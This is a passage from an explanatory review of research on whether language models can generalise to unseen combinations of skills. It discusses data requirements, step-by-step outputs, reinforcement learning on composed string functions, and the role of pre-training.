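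Larger models did not need less data. Chang and colleagues proved that a learner that only matches fragments needs a number of examples that grows as a power of the number of symbols, n. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this is n^c, where

c = 2.5 − 0.5/w

and w is the number of shared contexts the learner requires. The measured exponent was 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols requires nearly five times as many examples. The exponent did not change when the group made the model about 20 times larger, from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

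The model failed on a slightly different task, in which the second symbol affects the answer twice, once through the first function and again directly in the second. In this task, two pairs with the same intermediate result are interchangeable only if they also share that symbol. The model did not master unseen inputs even after training on nearly all the others, and enlarging it to 1.5 billion parameters made little difference. Accuracy reached 96% after 36,000 passes through the data, but the model had formed a separate internal representation of each intermediate result for each value of the second symbol, instead of learning the single shared step that a person would use.

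Chang and colleagues note that real tasks offer other ways to generalise. A learner can use general properties of a function, such as the fact that order doesn't matter in addition, or apply the same operation at several points. They used random tables to rule these out. So chance accuracy outside the limit shows that fragment matching fails there, but not that language models can only match fragments.

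### Combinations that are new only in name

*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* reports a clearer failure. Its small models learned to apply up to six functions in a row to a string of letters. In one version, each function was a random one-to-one substitution of letters. The models trained on 80% of the possible sequences of functions and were tested on the remaining 20%. Models that had to give only the final answer scored 0% on the unseen sequences, even those with just two functions. They were at least 90% accurate at applying sequences from training to new strings.

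The same kind of model seemed to generalise well with more ordinary functions, such as sorting the letters or picking the most common one. But many sequences of these functions give the same result. For example, picking the most common letter gives the same answer whether or not the letters are sorted first, so a model trained on one version already has the answer to the other. Accuracy on unseen sequences was about 70% when every test sequence had an equivalent in training, but fell to about 4% when the researchers put all equivalent sequences on the same side of the split between training and test.

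The researchers saw the same effect when they fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a much larger model, to predict the output of computer programs. Accuracy rose substantially if the fine-tuning data included other programs that did the same job, and only minimally if it did not. This held even when the researchers replaced the functions' names with random strings.

The paper therefore argues that a combination should count as unseen only if it does something new, not just because its parts haven't been listed together before. Skill-Mix defines its combinations by listing their parts. Because some skills overlap, the same passage could sometimes satisfy two prompts that list different skills. How often this happens is unknown, but it is another reason an unseen combination may be less new than its list of skills suggests.

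### Writing out the steps

Models in the same experiments did far better when they wrote down the result of each function before applying the next. On the random substitutions, these models were nearly perfect, while models that gave only the final answer scored 0%. Writing down each result made every step a familiar task with a visible input, so a new sequence required only steps the model had practised.

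This also explains most of Abedsoltan and colleagues' success with secret positions in rows of digits. Using a simple classifier on the model's internal state, they could tell which secret position it was about to use at each step with 91% to 100% accuracy. This suggests that the model first identified the next operation from the examples in the prompt and then carried it out.

The researchers found the same pattern in arithmetic. Each task applied a series of 25 operations, each either addition or multiplication, to a row of zeros and ones, giving more than 33 million possible tasks. Training on a few hundred of them was enough for a model to generalise to the rest. Models also generalised when translating a word through a chain of languages, but the number of training tasks needed grew in proportion to the length of the chain, faster than the theory predicts. The researchers suggest that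 errors accumulate along the chain.

Writing out the steps reduced the amount of data that Chang and colleagues' models needed, most of all in tasks with more steps, but the models still struggled when one symbol affected the answer twice. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, step-by-step models did well on sequences about as long as those in training but much worse on other lengths. Their accuracy also fell as the functions' positions in the test differed more from those in training. Abedsoltan and colleagues' test with a position missing from second place was an extreme case of this.

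### Whether training must include combinations

The models in those experiments trained on many combinations of skills and had to generalize to others. Training on single skills alone would be a harder test of whether a model can combine known parts. It would also be more convenient, because simpler tasks make it easier to design rewards and check answers, as *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) points out.

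Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 string functions, such as removing vowels or reversing the letters. The functions had meaningless names such as "func_16", so the model could not guess what they did. After the model had learned them one at a time, the researchers split the functions into two sets, trained it further on functions from one set, and tested it on combinations from the other.

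Part of this training used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. For comparison, the group also trained the model to imitate its own correct solutions. The table shows the model's accuracy on combinations from the held-out set.

| Further training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
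| Imitating correct solutions for pairs | 15% | 2.6% at most |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Practice on single functions was not enough to teach the model to combine them, even though its accuracy on single functions reached about 90%. Practice on pairs helped with new pairs, and also with sets of three and four that the model had never practised. Before practising pairs, the model ignored the combination altogether in most of its wrong answers to three-function problems, for instance by applying only one function. Afterwards it stopped doing this, and its most common error was applying a single function incorrectly.

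The ability also carried over to the number puzzle Countdown. After learning to combine string functions, a model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 35% of three-number puzzles, up from about 17%. A model that had not learned those basics failed completely.

On problems with five functions, the model trained with reinforcement learning led the same model without that training by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 with roughly a thousand. On easy problems, the model without the training caught up when it got many more attempts. Critics argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model produce more often what it could already produce occasionally. If so, the model without the training should have caught up on the five-function problems too.

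Imitation failed here, although it had worked for Zhao and colleagues. Their chatbots imitated a much stronger model, whereas this model imitated its own successful attempts. The tasks also differ in that one wrong step here makes the final string wrong, while a weak metaphor in Zhao and colleagues' task doesn't invalidate the syllogism next to it. These results don't show that either method is generally better for teaching models to combine skills.

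*OMEGA* (2025) tested whether models could combine mathematical skills they had practised separately, and concluded that reinforcement learning did little to help. Yuan and colleagues think the training failed to help much because it gave the models no incentive to combine skills. Their own results fit this explanation, but other experiments suggest that rewarding models for combining skills may not be enough.

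*Select and Improve* (2026) describes models that had already learned to solve single algebra problems. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five such problems did not improve them at all unless their earlier fine-tuning had included some chains of two. The paper acknowledges that this result is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings.

Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, also credit the fine-tuning that came before reinforcement learning. They had models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters write short programs. A few fine-tuning examples that allowed no shortcut taught the models to combine operations, but ten times as many examples with shortcuts did not. Reinforcement learning preserved the ability but did not extend it to deeper combinations.

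Pre-training may explain some of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues started with a model already trained on a vast amount of text and code, which probably included nested functions, even if not these ones. To remove this doubt, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) trained a model from scratch on invented rules for rewriting strings. One rule might replace "ae" with "c", and another "bc" with "a". The model learned to apply rules one at a time, then received a reward for reducing a long string to a single target symbol.

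The harder problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within the space allowed. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the test problems at the two hardest levels with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. It had begun to merge steps, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a". The researchers could check every step against the rules, so they know that most of these shortcuts were valid and that none appeared in the pre-training data as a single step.

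This worked only if the pre-training data included examples of string-shortening rules applied one after another. When the rules appeared just as often overall but more often in isolation, reinforcement learning rarely produced merged steps. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning builds procedures from ingredients provided by pre-training.

### What decides between success and failure

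Overall, models handled unseen combinations well when they had practised each part in the role it would have in the combination, had trained on varied combinations of other parts, and could write out intermediate results. They tended to fail when they had practised the parts only separately, when they had to give the final answer in one step, or when the test examples were much longer than any in training. Shortcuts in the training data could make a model look more capable than it was. Researchers who tried larger models still found these problems.

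GPT-4 probably met the first two conditions. Ordinary writing of many kinds often combines two or three skills, so a model trained on it gets far more practice at combining than most models in these experiments. It would not be surprising if GPT-4 learned from that practice to combine a few more skills. Its scores also fall steadily as k rises, similar to how Yuan and colleagues' results fell as they added functions.

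But Skill-Mix is only loosely comparable to the artificial tasks. It doesn't require one skill to work on the output of another, which should make it easier than a chain of functions. Its topic does have to fit every skill at once, though, a little like the symbol that affected the answer twice in Chang and colleagues' harder task. No one appears to have tested whether this causes similar trouble in prose.

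### Novelty by date

Dates can also show that a model's output is new, without access to its training data. If a model writes a correct proof for a mathematical problem that nobody had solved before, it can't have learned a finished, published proof in training. This test needs no estimate of coverage, but it works only where people know which results already exist, and nobody keeps a record of which combinations of metaphors and fallacies have been written.

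The methods and steps in such a proof are harder to date. Earlier papers in the training data may contain its main method, in which case the model only has to combine known steps. Someone may also have worked out a similar proof without publishing it and shared part of it with the model, or given the model hints while it was working. The date shows that the finished proof was not yet public, but not how much of it the model contributed.
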